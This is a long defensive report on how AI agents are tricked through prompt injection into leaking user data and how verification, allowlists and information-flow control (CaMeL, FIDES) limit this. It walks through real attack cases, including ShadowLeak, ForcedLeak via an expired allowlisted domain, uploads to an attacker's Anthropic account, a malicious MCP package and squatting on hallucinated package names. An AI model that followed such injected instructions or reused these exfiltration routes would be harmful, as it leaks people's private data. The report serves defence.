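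OpenAI advises developers to ask what controls a human in the agent's position would have, and to build those. In its example, a customer-service worker has rules to follow, a refund limit set by the employer, and software that flags possible phishing emails.

The example slightly understates the problem. An employer can budget for a few wrongly paid refunds, but it cannot recover a Social Security number after a stranger has read it. An agent that handles such data needs limits on what it can send and to whom, because a cap on the amount would not help when one disclosure is enough to cause harm.

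In an earlier statement about its Atlas browser, OpenAI likened prompt injection to scams on the web. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls this comparison misleading. It argues that phishing exploits human weaknesses such as inattention and time pressure, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in language models, which cannot reliably distinguish their user's instructions from an attacker's. Although people can learn to resist scams, only the developer can repair the model. The article therefore objects that the comparison shifts responsibility to users, or at least makes agents' failures seem acceptable because people fail too.

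The objection is strong when an attack relies on a hidden command, since a competent employee would not obey a stranger's order just because it appeared in a document. It is weaker for claimed services, because a model that treated the expenses guide purely as information would still have to decide whether to believe it, as would a new employee. The training studies also cast doubt on the claim that people can learn to resist.

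In OpenAI's example, the employer is responsible for the refund limits, and the developer would be responsible for the equivalent limits on an agent. The Decoder has a better case against some of OpenAI's advice to Atlas users, such as checking confirmation requests carefully and avoiding broad instructions, because those precautions depend on the user's attention.

### What carries over to agents

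How well a cover story fits the target's situation probably matters for agents too. In the ShadowLeak demonstration, the lookup seemed to be part of the user's research, and in the Antigravity one, the invented tool appeared in a guide the user had supplied. But these are individual demonstrations. An equivalent of the Indiana experiment would give agents the same request with and without a connection to their task, and compare how often they sent the data.

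An agent may also be less able than an employee to notice that a cover story doesn't fit the recipient's situation. NIST staff rejected the fake emails because they never handled invoices, had not ordered anything or saw no message light on their phone. An agent that has just opened a mailbox has little of this background. But it could look up every unknown sender in a staff directory, which only some of the NIST staff did.

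Claimed authority seems to carry over to agents as well. The ShadowLeak email said the agent had full authorization, and the Notion document presented the attacker's server as an internal system. As with the colonel's rank at West Point, the recipient had only the sender's word for these claims. However, developers can train models to give such claims in an email no weight, a protection the cadets lacked.

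The findings on fatigue apply less well to agents. Hydari and colleagues cite research showing that multitasking and a heavy load on working memory make people worse at detecting phishing. An agent doesn't tire as people do, and software can make it run the same check on its hundredth address as on its first. But the user's fatigue still matters if the agent asks a busy user to approve each step.

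A company's employees also differ from one another, while its agents may all be copies of one model. Three quarters of the employees in the 15-month study never performed a dangerous action, and some who recognised a fake reported it quickly. Lain and colleagues estimate that if phishing emails reached 100 people in a company of 1,000, between 8 and 25 would report them, and the first report would probably arrive within five minutes. The company could then warn everyone else.

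Copies of one model offer less of this protection because a story that deceives one copy is likely to deceive many others doing similar work. The copies do not always act alike, since their tasks differ and their output is partly random. However, a successful repair also reaches every copy. OpenAI could fix the ShadowLeak flaw for all users at once, whereas a company has to train its employees one by one.

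Attackers can also practise on an agent without alerting the intended victim. With an account on the same AI product, they can test one version of an attack after another, much as Radware's researchers did before they found one that worked. Repeated attempts also work on people, as the rise from 10% to 56% in San Diego suggests, but each email gives the recipient another chance to report it.

Practice can also be automated. The Decoder describes an automated attacker that OpenAI built to test its browser agent. The attacker writes a prompt injection, tries it in a simulator, and revises it using a record of how the agent reasoned and acted. OpenAI trains its agents against the attacks it finds, so defenders also benefit from unlimited attempts.

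An attack that rarely works can still be dangerous if the attacker keeps trying. Repeated attempts do not weaken a limit on where the agent can send data, provided that software outside the model enforces the limit and the attacker cannot receive data at a permitted destination.

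## What an agent can verify about a service, and how

Limiting an agent to permitted addresses protects the user only if someone has found out who receives the data at each one. Before sending user data, an agent can gather evidence about the recipient, ranging from a simple response at the address to cryptographic proof of what software the server runs. The value of each piece depends mainly on how hard it would be for an attacker to produce.

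### How much a passed check is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, makes this exact:

odds after passing = odds before × (share of genuine services that pass ÷ share of fakes that pass)

Suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten services an agent reads about are genuine, so the odds that any one of them is genuine are 9 to 1. If 99% of genuine services and 95% of fakes have a valid security certificate, finding one raises the odds only to about 9.4 to 1. Suppose also that the finance department lists 60% of genuine services on its own page, and that attackers get 1% of fakes onto it. Finding the service there raises the odds from 9 to 1 to 540 to 1.

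An agent can learn more when a service fails a weak check than when it fails a stronger one. With the same figures, a missing certificate lowers the odds that the service is genuine from 9:1 to 1.8:1. A missing listing lowers them only to about 3.6:1, because the finance department leaves many genuine services off its page.

### Two rules for any check

A check must not rely on the source of the claim. An intruder who added the validation service to the expenses guide could also add a link to a page describing it as genuine. Fake services would then pass the check as often as genuine ones, so passing would not make a service more likely to be genuine.

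Sources that agree may also have all copied from one original. In January 2026 the security researcher Charlie Eriksen found 237 public code repositories that told agents to run react-codeshift, a package that had never existed. A package is a bundle of code that developers install by name from a public registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* explains that a model had apparently merged the names of two real tools while writing a batch of instruction files, which other people then copied. An agent that counted mentions would have found 237 repositories in agreement. Eriksen registered the name with an empty package and saw one to four downloads on most of the following days, probably from agents following the instructions.

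Asking a model whether a name is real is a poor check when the model itself made up the name. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Skills That Don't Exist*, studied the names of skills, which are small sets of instructions that teach an agent a task. Models asked to tell real names from invented ones reached a balanced accuracy of 51%, where guessing gives 50%. Web search did not solve the problem either. It often returns results for a skill nobody has published, because the invented name describes a real capability or borrows the name of a familiar product.

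A second model helps little if it resembles the first. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) gave a larger Llama model the coding requests that a small one had failed, and it also failed about 84% of them. Many of these requests were deliberately difficult, but Raj and Sahu still recommend a second model from a different family.

A check must also leave out the data it is meant to protect. Notion's agent broke this rule when it put client data into a web search. Removing private details from each address is not always enough, because a sequence of addresses can reveal them even if no single address does. According to Willison, the website that deceived Claude with an invented sign-in procedure in July 2026 got it to spell out the user's details by following links that each stood for one letter. Anthropic has since stopped Claude's page-reading tool from following links it finds in the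 pages it reads.

The agent should therefore check with third parties first and give them only the service's name or domain. For the expense claim, it could look up who registered the domain and ask the finance department about it, without mentioning the hotel bill or contacting the service.

### Why a response proves little

A response at the address is the weakest evidence that a service is genuine, because attackers can set up fake services and register names that models have invented. Researchers have measured invented names most thoroughly for software packages. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models write 576,000 code samples and checked whether the packages they named existed. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models and checked the names against the live registries.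 Yuan and colleagues tested skill names with 15,000 prompts. *Phantom Squatting*, a June 2026 report by Palo Alto Networks' security research team, Unit 42, covers web addresses that two small models gave for the services of 913 brands.

| Study | What the models named | Share that did not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Spracklen and colleagues | Packages | 5.2% for commercial models, 21.7% for open ones |
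| Churilov | Packages | 3.6% to 5.0%, depending on the model |
| Yuan and colleagues | Skills | 6.5% to 62.0%, depending on the model or agent |
| Unit 42 | Web addresses | 37% |

The rows are not directly comparable because Yuan and colleagues counted each distinct name once, the package studies counted every mention, and Unit 42 designed its prompts to make models invent addresses. The two package studies suggest that the best models improved little between 2024 and early 2026, although the one open model in Churilov's test did about as well as the commercial ones. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) found that models also invented the owner for 92% of recently popular code repositories.

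Attackers can exploit these errors because models repeat them. Spracklen's team took 500 prompts that had produced invented packages and repeated each one ten times. IT Brew (2025) reports that 43% of the invented names appeared all ten times. An attacker can collect such names by prompting the same public models, then publish harmful packages under them. Registration is free, and according to Churilov neither PyPI nor npm reviews first-time uploads. All five of the models Churilov tested invented the same 104 names, so one registration could reach users of several companies' products.

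Few of these names seem to have owners so far. Of the 2,282 invented names that Churilov tracked, 25 (1.1%) had an owner about six months later, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had previously removed as malware.

Raj and Sahu seem to contradict this. Their detector flagged a package name as invented 179 times, and in half of those cases the name already existed on PyPI. The results differ largely because the studies define "invented" differently. Churilov counted a name as invented only if nobody had registered it when the model produced it, whereas Raj and Sahu also counted existing packages that looked suspicious. Their detector relied mainly on how many maintainers a package had and whether it linked to GitHub, and one of the packages it flagged may belong to Mozilla. Some of the existing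 packages it flagged are therefore probably harmless, but checking only whether a package exists would have let all of them through.

A stricter test can also leave the agent with little to recommend. Yuan and colleagues reduced the rate of invented skill names from 40.8% to 3.2% by giving models search results. The best-protected system still named the right skill only about one time in six, and it was safe mostly because it often gave no answer.

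Unit 42's results are the most directly relevant to endpoints. Unit 42 monitored registrations of the domains its models had invented, and reports that attackers registered several of them 23 to 51 days after the models first produced them. One of these domains impersonated a postal service's online marketplace to steal payment details. The timing doesn't prove that the attackers got the names from a model. Another attacker registered a domain made of a bank's name followed by "business" 11 months before Unit 42's models produced it, and a person could easily think of that name. The agent is at risk either way, because it may invent an address that a criminal already owns.

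### What a domain name can show

A certificate is slightly better evidence than a response. Web traffic normally travels over TLS, an encryption protocol in which the server presents a certificate for its domain name. To get an ordinary certificate, an applicant shows a certificate authority that they control the domain, for example by placing a specified file on the website. By checking the certificate, the agent can confirm that its connection is encrypted and that nobody has redirected it to a different domain. But anyone who buys a domain can get a certificate within minutes, often for free. For a page on a large hosting platform, the certificate identifies only the platform.

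Registration records show the domain's age and sometimes its owner. Unit 42 compares a suspicious domain's registration date, registrar, organisation and name servers with those of the brand's known domains. A mismatch is a useful warning, especially if the domain is only days old. Unit 42 saw attackers put up harmful content within hours of registering a domain, before any blocklist could include the domain.

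However, a contractor that started business last month also has a new domain, and many honest owners keep their names out of public records. An older domain is also only weak evidence that a site is safe, because the fake bank site had operated for almost a year before Unit 42 found it, and domains can change hands. In a 2025 demonstration that Willison describes, researchers registered an expired domain that Salesforce's software still trusted, and used it to receive customer data.

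### Confirmation from the organisation

A mention on the organisation's own website is much stronger evidence, because an attacker would have to break into the site to fake it. The agent has to reach the site through an independent source, such as an address the user has saved or one printed in a contract, rather than through a link in the original claim.

An AI-generated answer is also a poor way to find a service's address. TechRadar's *ChatGPT and other AI tools could be putting users at risk* describes research by the security company Netcraft in which simple requests for a brand's login page produced unsafe addresses. In one case, the AI search engine Perplexity recommended a fake Wells Fargo site. Smaller brands were at greater risk because the models' training data contained less about them, and an expense-validation firm is probably one of them.

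For the expense claim, the agent needs confirmation from two organisations. The validation firm can confirm that the upload address is its own, but only the employer can confirm that it hired the firm. Another page on the same wiki would be weak evidence of the hiring, since an intruder who edited the guide could have edited that page too. A supplier list that only the finance department can change would be stronger evidence.

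### Registries and signed descriptions

Some registries check who owns a name before listing a service under it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools, which it calls servers. Its official registry was still in preview in late November 2026. According to the MCP documentation, a publisher can use a name based on a GitHub account after logging in to that account. To use a name based on a web domain, the publisher must add a record to the domain's settings or host a file on the site. Only an organisation's owners can publish under its GitHub name, so an ordinary member cannot replace the organisation's servers. According to Glama (2026), which reproduces the registry's rules, publishers must also control any packages they list.

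An agent that already knows the validation firm's domain can check in the registry whether a tool comes from the firm. If it doesn't know the domain, the registry is less helpful, because a stranger can legitimately buy a similar domain and publish under it. The ownership checks also don't establish that a tool handles data safely.

Agents can also find one another through descriptions they publish themselves. In the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), each agent has a "card", a file that lists its skills and the endpoint where it accepts work. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes an attack in which someone copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the endpoint. A digital signature can expose the change. The publisher puts the card into a standard format and signs it with a private key. The client then checks the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has altered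 the endpoint.

But an attacker can sign a fake card with their own key. The signature can include an address where the client can fetch the public key, and a client that accepts any key it finds there is trusting the same source whose claim it is checking. Ghumare notes that clients have to decide separately whether they trust the organisation behind a key, and that A2A has no standard registry to help them. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* advises operators to decide in advance which signers to accept and what to do when a key is withdrawn.

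Signing is also optional. AG2, a framework for building agents, signs cards only if the developer supplies a signer. An attacker can remove the signature from a copied card, so signing protects only clients that reject unsigned cards.

### Limiting what a recipient can do

Other methods limit the damage a dishonest recipient can do. An agent often proves that it may use an account by sending an access token, a string of characters that works like a temporary key. Unless the token's use is restricted, a dishonest service could use it to access the user's account elsewhere.

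OAuth, the usual system for issuing tokens, has an extension called resource indicators that addresses this. The agent names the service it wants to use, and the authorisation server issues a token for that service only. Other services should reject it. MCP has required clients to name the intended server in this way since June 2025, and it requires servers to refuse tokens meant for other servers. A validation service that received a token issued only for itself could not use it to read the employee's mail.

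This protects accounts but not the receipts, which the service can read as soon as they arrive. It also doesn't help if the agent gives the mailbox token itself to a stranger, because the mailbox would still accept it. Preventing that requires tokens that work only with a secret key the agent holds.

Remote attestation lets a client check what software a server runs before sending it any data. When the server starts, its hardware computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the software and signs it with a protected key. The client can then compare the fingerprint with those of versions it accepts.

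Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, uses this method for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. The device encrypts each request so that only servers with approved software can read it. Apple records the fingerprints of that software in a public log and publishes the software for outside researchers to inspect. Apple therefore cannot easily run a secret version that keeps users' data.

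Attestation identifies the software, but someone still has to check whether it is safe. The user also has to trust the hardware and its maker, and in this case Apple designs the device, the servers and the chips that sign the fingerprints. The method suits a company that controls both ends of the connection. An outside firm that validates receipts is unlikely to offer anything similar.

### A malicious helper and a tool that changed

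Attackers can pass many of these checks without faking anything, by publishing a harmful program under their own name. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) gives the example of a package with instructions for an agent to run a helper program before testing the code. The helper supposedly downloads files the tests need, but actually sends out all the data it can reach.

The request is plausible, since tests often need extra files. The helper exists, and it comes from an ordinary registry over a connection with a valid certificate. A check of who published it might show that it belongs to the same developer as the main package, but that doesn't help if the developer is the attacker. Willison does not see how auto mode, in which Claude Code works without asking the user to approve each step, could prevent such an attack. He favours running agents where they cannot reach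 data or tools that could cause harm.

A tool can also be harmless when the user checks it and become harmful later. In 2025 a developer published postmark-mcp, an npm package that let agents send email through the email delivery service Postmark. The security company Koi reports that the first 15 versions worked properly. The next one, version 1.0.16, added a line that sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates this version to 17 September 2025. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, confirms that the package turned malicious in that version.

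The scale of the theft is uncertain. Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day went to the developer, assuming that a fifth of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads represented organisations using it. ThaiCERT gives a total of just over 1,643 downloads, which makes the estimate look high. Automated scanners also download packages that nobody uses, and Eriksen says they typically account for 60 to 100 downloads on a new package's first day.

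Checking Postmark's official documentation would have exposed the package from the beginning. Postmark says it had never published an MCP server on npm, and advises users to avoid any package its documentation does not list. A background check on the developer would have been misleading, since Koi found a software engineer with a real name and a record of legitimate projects. Testing the package would also have been misleading for 15 versions.

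An official tool could change in the same way, because verifying who runs a service doesn't establish what they will do next. Users of postmark-mcp could at least have stayed on a version they had reviewed until someone examined the update. Users of a remote service don't have that choice, because its operator can change the software without changing its address, certificate or registry name. Attestation could reveal the change, but someone would still have to inspect the new version.

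The agent had no sign that anything was wrong. It asked the tool to send a message to the right person, and the tool did so and reported success. The hidden copy went out afterwards, and only a control on the mail system or the network could have stopped it. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi got in touch, but the copies already on users' computers kept forwarding email.

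## Lists of permitted services and of what each may receive

A limit on where an agent can send data still works when the agent believes a false claim. The simplest is an allowlist, a list of destinations the agent may contact. Software blocks every other destination or refers it to the user. A finer limit also depends on the data, so a website could receive a search query but not a home address.

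### How a list decides

Suppose the agent filing the expense claim tries to upload the hotel bill, and the model writes a tool call that contains a web address. Before the request leaves, a separate program checks whether the domain name in the address is on the list. This program is often a proxy, a relay that all the agent's traffic must pass through. The program forwards the request if the domain is listed, and otherwise either drops it and returns an error or asks the user what to do. A strict list contains only exact names, while a looser one uses wildcards that cover every subdomain of a name.

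The proxy checks whether two names match and doesn't read the expenses guide or the model's reasoning. A cover story can lead the model to treat the upload as urgent, authorised and harmless, but it doesn't change the result of that check.

The same holds when the user has also been deceived. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 exercise in which a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to run in Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup, but one step sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude completed that step in 24 of 25 attempts. Training the model to distrust instructions in documents would not have helped, because this instruction came from the user. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's network and file access would have stopped this.

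Such a limit can fail if exceptions to it are too easy to get. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox (the restricted area where the agent's commands run) decides whether to apply the restrictions to each command. According to Anthropic, a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user can get that process to run a command without the restrictions. The first version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, ran entirely inside a virtual machine, and no component could grant an exception.

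### The Silent Egress experiments

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, tested an allowlist against an invented requirement. They asked an agent to summarise a web page that included a false requirement for the agent to verify its connection first by sending the user's API key to a certain address. An API key is a secret string that gives programs access to an account.

The researchers put the text in four parts of the page, delivered the page directly or through redirects, and had the agent send the key either whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times. Data reached the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%). In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer gave no sign of the attack. In 120 runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted that server.

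Lan and colleagues then tested defences separately, on a version of the attack that had worked every time:

| Defence | Runs in which data leaked |
|---|---|
| None | 30 of 30 |
| Tags marking web text as untrusted | 30 of 30 |
| An instruction never to obey web text | 20 of 30 |
| The tags and the instruction together | 17 of 30 |
| Domain allowlist | 0 of 30 |

With the allowlist in place, the agent still tried to send the key in all 30 runs. The list blocked these attempts without making the model any harder to deceive. But the result of zero leaks follows almost directly from the test's design, because the researchers deliberately chose an attacker's domain that was plainly not on the list. They point out that a real attacker could use a compromised legitimate site instead.

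The leak rates are weak evidence about current products because the agent ran on a small open model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, with the key in plain view and almost no safety instructions. The newer Claude models resisted all 720 attempts in July 2026, which is evidence against Lan and colleagues' argument that more capable models might be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better.

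Filters that inspect the outgoing data also had no leaks, but those results are harder to interpret. One filter blocked addresses containing words such as "password", and the agent tried to send the key in only seven of 30 runs. Another blocked random-looking strings, and the agent never tried to send the key. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided random-looking strings while this second filter was active, but they don't explain how it could have known about the filter. Such filters can also miss data sent in pieces because each fragment looks harmless, whereas an allowlist blocks every fragment because they all go to the same unlisted domain.

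### Redirects and an expired domain

A list fails when a permitted domain leads to a recipient the list's author did not mean to include. OpenAI cites redirects as one reason lists of trusted sites are not enough. Many legitimate websites forward visitors to other addresses, so a request can begin at a permitted domain and end at an attacker's server. If the proxy checks only the first domain, it lets the request through. Repeating the check at every redirect prevents this, as long as the software following the redirects reports each new address to the proxy.

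An expired domain is harder to notice, because the name on the list stays the same while its owner changes. In a demonstration called ForcedLeak, researchers at Noma Security registered such a domain and used it against Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents that work with a company's customer records. They hid instructions in the description field of a Salesforce web form that members of the public use to leave their details as potential customers. When an employee later asked the agent about the new entry, the agent collected other potential customers' email addresses and put them in the URL of an image. Displaying the image sent the email addresses to Noma's server.

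Salesforce's software would load images only from a list of approved domains, which should have prevented this theft, but one of those domains had expired. According to Noma, quoted in *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* (Martin, 2025), the theft would have been impossible without a way past the list. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the expired domain was for sale for as little as $5 and that the flaw received a severity score of 9.4 out of 10.

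Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025. Salesforce recovered the domain and, as Willison notes, corrected its list before adding a second control called Trusted URLs. Since 8 September, this control has stopped Agentforce agents from sending output to any address not on a list of trusted ones. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* says that customers' administrators had to add every outside domain their agents needed to the list, or the agents' work would be interrupted. In August, Salesforce's *Security Advisories* also announced that agents would ask a person to confirm more of their standard actions, such as cancelling an order.

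Trusted URLs is another allowlist, so it can go out of date in the same way. Each entry reflects a judgement about whoever owned the domain when somebody added it. The owner of a list could at least monitor when its domains are due for renewal and remove those that nobody uses. PromptArmor also advises Salesforce customers to avoid wildcards that cover sites where the public can post content, and to block images from any domain that doesn't need to supply them.

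### An attacker with an account on the same service

A third kind of failure occurs when the domain belongs to the company the list's author intended, but the attacker is also a customer there. Antigravity's default list had this fault because it included a public service on which anyone could record requests. Anthropic made a less obvious version of the mistake with its own servers.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic let the code that Claude runs for users connect to the internet. By default, the code could reach only a short list of domains, mostly sites that supply software packages. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes how the security researcher Johann Rehberger noticed Anthropic's own API on the list. Programs can use this API to store files as well as to send requests to Claude, and the API key in the request determines whose account receives the files. Rehberger put hidden instructions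 and his own key in a test document. Claude followed the instructions, saving the user's latest conversation to a file and uploading it to Rehberger's account. Each upload could be up to 30 MB.

Rehberger reported this on 25 October. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope, then reversed the decision on 30 October. The flaw was still there when Anthropic released Cowork in January 2026. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that a document with hidden text could make Cowork upload a loan estimate, which included parts of social security numbers, to a stranger's Anthropic account. Cowork never asked for approval. PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, but in another test Opus 4.5 leaked customer records through the same route.

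Apostol (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* that Anthropic at first stressed that users should watch for suspicious behaviour, then confirmed that it would update Cowork's virtual machine. The eventual fix was a proxy inside the virtual machine that checks each request's credentials as well as its domain. It forwards a request to Anthropic's API only if the request carries the token issued for that session, so an attacker's key no longer works. The check has to happen on the user's side because Anthropic's servers cannot tell a request from Cowork apart from any other customer's request. The fix was in place by the end of May, when Willison (2026) recommended Anthropic's article about it.

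Anthropic writes that it had thought of the list as a filter on destinations and now regards each entry as a "capability grant". Permitting a domain permits everything that anyone can do there. If the validation firm in the expense claim rents its upload page from a large hosting company, listing the hosting company's domain would also permit uploads to all its other customers. The list would have to name the firm's own address, or the proxy would have to check which account receives the files.

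### Strict lists and false alarms

OpenAI's other objection is that a strict list produces frequent warnings about harmless websites, because people visit far more than a handful of well-known ones. OpenAI argues that these warnings can train people to click through without thinking. For automatic page requests, it therefore prefers to check the exact web address instead of the domain.

The objection is convincing for ChatGPT, whose users might ask about anything, but much less so for an agent with one job. The expense agent needs the mailbox, the wiki, the claim form and the validation firm, and the finance department can name all four in advance. *Environment Steering* (2026), a proposal for generating such rules automatically, partly supports this reply. It treats a list of destinations as a sufficient defence against exfiltration when the user's task names the destination, because the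 data then cannot reach an attacker whatever the message contains.

Firm limits on where an agent can send data can also reduce how often it asks for permission. Claude Code originally asked before every command and every use of the network. Anthropic then added a sandbox, which blocks network access by default but otherwise lets the agent work freely within it, and permission prompts fell by 84%. The reduction might be smaller for an agent that books travel, because much programming work can be done without contacting new services.

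The remaining drawback is that someone has to keep the list up to date. If the finance department hires a new validation firm and forgets to list it, every claim fails. That would be annoying, but the request to add the firm would at least go to somebody who knows whether the employer hired it.

### Permission that depends on the data

A list of domains treats all data alike. If the validation firm is on it, the agent can send the firm a hotel bill or the doctor's letter from the same mailbox. To allow the bill but block the letter, software has to track where each piece of data came from and who may see it. Computer scientists call this method information-flow control and have used it in other software since the 1970s.

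CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere introduced in 2025, applies it to agents. It divides the work between two models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out their plan:

1. The first model sees the user's request but no emails, web pages or other untrusted text. It writes a short computer program that sets out which tools to call and in what order.
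2. The interpreter runs the program. When a tool returns an email, the interpreter stores the text as a variable, so the first model never reads it.
3. If the program needs a detail from the email, such as a date, the interpreter passes the text to a second model. This model can extract the detail but cannot call any tools.
4. The interpreter attaches two labels to every value. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, one records the value's sources and the other records who may read it.
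5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short piece of code that examines the labels. If the policy does not permit the call, the interpreter does not make it.

The separation in the first three steps stops an email from adding a tool call to the plan, but the email can still supply false data to a call that the plan already includes. If the plan is to send a report to the address in an email, an attacker who wrote the email chooses the address. The labels are meant to prevent this by letting the policy require that a recipient's address come from the user. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that tests CaMeL among other defences, describes CaMeL's policies as checks on where each argument of a tool call came from.

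Microsoft's FIDES uses similar labels but gives the planning model more freedom. CaMeL's program cannot depend on what the tools return. In FIDES, the model may open a stored variable and read it, but the software then treats everything the model writes afterwards as untrusted and restricts its later actions. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, define two basic rules. An action with consequences, such as a bank transfer, may go ahead only if nothing untrusted has influenced the decision. And an agent may send data only if

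recipients ⊆ permitted readers

which means that everyone who would receive the data must be among those allowed to read it. When software combines two pieces of data, only people who could read both may read the result. If Ann, Bob and Carla may read one file, and Bob, Carla and David may read another, only Bob and Carla may read a summary of the two.

### A home address and a search query

The second rule alone would have stopped a leak like ShadowLeak's, which used a fake compliance page to request a home address from an HR email. FIDES treats only an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, which would exclude the page.

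| Request | Who may read the data | Who would receive it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the web for advice on welcoming new staff | Anyone, since the words come from the user's request | The search company | Sent |
| Open the compliance page with the home address in the URL | HR and the user | The page's unknown operator | Blocked |
| Search the web for the home address | HR and the user | The search company | Blocked |

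The software blocks the transfer without having to find out whether the compliance page is genuine, because the page's operator is not among the permitted readers. It would also block a real compliance system until someone with authority over the HR data added that system to the list. Encoding the address, as Radware's researchers had Deep Research do, would not help the attacker, because a value calculated from the address keeps the address's label.

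The third row would also have stopped Notion's agent from sending client data through a web search tool. A domain allowlist could not have distinguished between the two searches, since both go to the same company.

In the first row, if the model has already read the HR email when it writes the search query, the software cannot tell which words the email influenced. It has to give the whole query the email's label, and would then block a harmless search. To avoid this, both CaMeL and FIDES can keep text in variables that the planning model does not see.

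The labels can also be too permissive. Costa and colleagues treat the user's own messages as public by default. In OpenAI's tax-credit example, the user typed a social security number into the request. The default label allows anyone to read that number, so the rule on readers would let the agent send it to the instant-check page. A developer can assign a stricter label, but must think to do so.

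### What the labels cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals in four simulated workplaces. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, an agent without defences carried out 152 injected attacks. An agent using FIDES carried out 21 with the policy checks off. With the checks on, AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks, but the researchers examined each one and judged that none was a real success.

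The labels in this test were unusually well informed because the researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company labelling its own data would have to guess what an attacker could alter, and if it guessed wrong, the result of zero would no longer hold.

The share of tasks completed, in tests without attacks, fell considerably:

| Workplace | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
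|---|---|---|---|
| Email and calendar | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than an ordinary agent, by which they mean the agent in the middle column. Its completion rate was 16 to 46 percentage points lower than that of an agent without checks.

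Part of this loss occurred because GPT-4o handled variables poorly. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, raised FIDES's score on travel from 41% to 68%, and current models would probably do better. But some of the failures were by design. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file, such as a bill, and follow the instructions in it, which the checks exist to prevent. In 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, the agent has to read some data before it can know what to do. A more capable model cannot complete all of these tasks unless somebody relaxes the policy.

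CaMeL has a similar problem. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) puts the loss of completed tasks at up to 30% on AgentDojo, citing CaMeL and FIDES. The paper says that, in return, untrusted data cannot influence a consequential action if the labels and policies are correct. *SPA* (2026) observes that when policies are this detailed, the guarantee depends on someone writing each tool's policy correctly and completely.

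CaMeL also has smaller drawbacks. It was much slower than simple filters when *ToolFence* (2026) ran them on the same tasks, partly because its programs are longer than ordinary tool calls. It also needs an exact description of what each tool's output will look like, because its planning model writes the program before any tool has returned anything. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, had to add these descriptions to every tool in its tests. The paper presents this as a modest job that a developer does once.

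Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom also worked on FIDES, think the usual comparison with undefended agents is unfair, because a company would rarely let such an agent make payments by itself. A person would have to approve each payment, and the labels make many of those approvals unnecessary. Their agent, Prudentia, is built on FIDES but also gives the model information about the labels and policies so that the model can plan around them. On AgentDojo, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without human help and needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals.

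Other successors try to reduce the work of labelling. *APPA* (2026) lets a developer add labels gradually and run tools that have none yet. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats how finely to label the text in a model's context, which may mix several sources, as an open question. A single label for everything blocks too much, and a label for each sentence is hard to maintain once the model rephrases the text.

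### Chrome's limits on sites

Google's Chrome browser uses a coarser version that needs no labels on individual data. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a design in which the browser keeps two sets of origins (roughly, websites) for each task. The agent may only read sites in the first set but may also click and type on sites in the second, so it can pass data only to the second set. When the agent tries to visit a new site, a separate component decides whether the site is relevant to the user's task. This component does not receive the text of web pages, so a cover story on a page cannot influence it directly.

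That makes the design more flexible than a fixed list and suits it to a browser that people use for everything. But the separate component judges relevance, whereas a list only compares names. An official-sounding web address like the one in ShadowLeak might well seem relevant to a report on a new employee. Within one task, the agent can also enter anything it has read into any site where it is allowed to type. CaMeL and FIDES could block the home address and let the rest through.

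Parker wrote that the first version would track only the sites where the agent may type. In early 2026, *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner) tested seven browsers with built-in agents and found that Chrome's agent met the preconditions for carrying private data from one site to another if a prompt injection succeeded. It demonstrated a complete attack only on OpenAI's Atlas. In August, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) repeated that Chrome limits agents to sites relevant to the task, but did not say whether the browser now tracks both sets. For business customers, Google also applies rules that take the data into account and block transfers of sensitive data, such as financial records, to public AI services.

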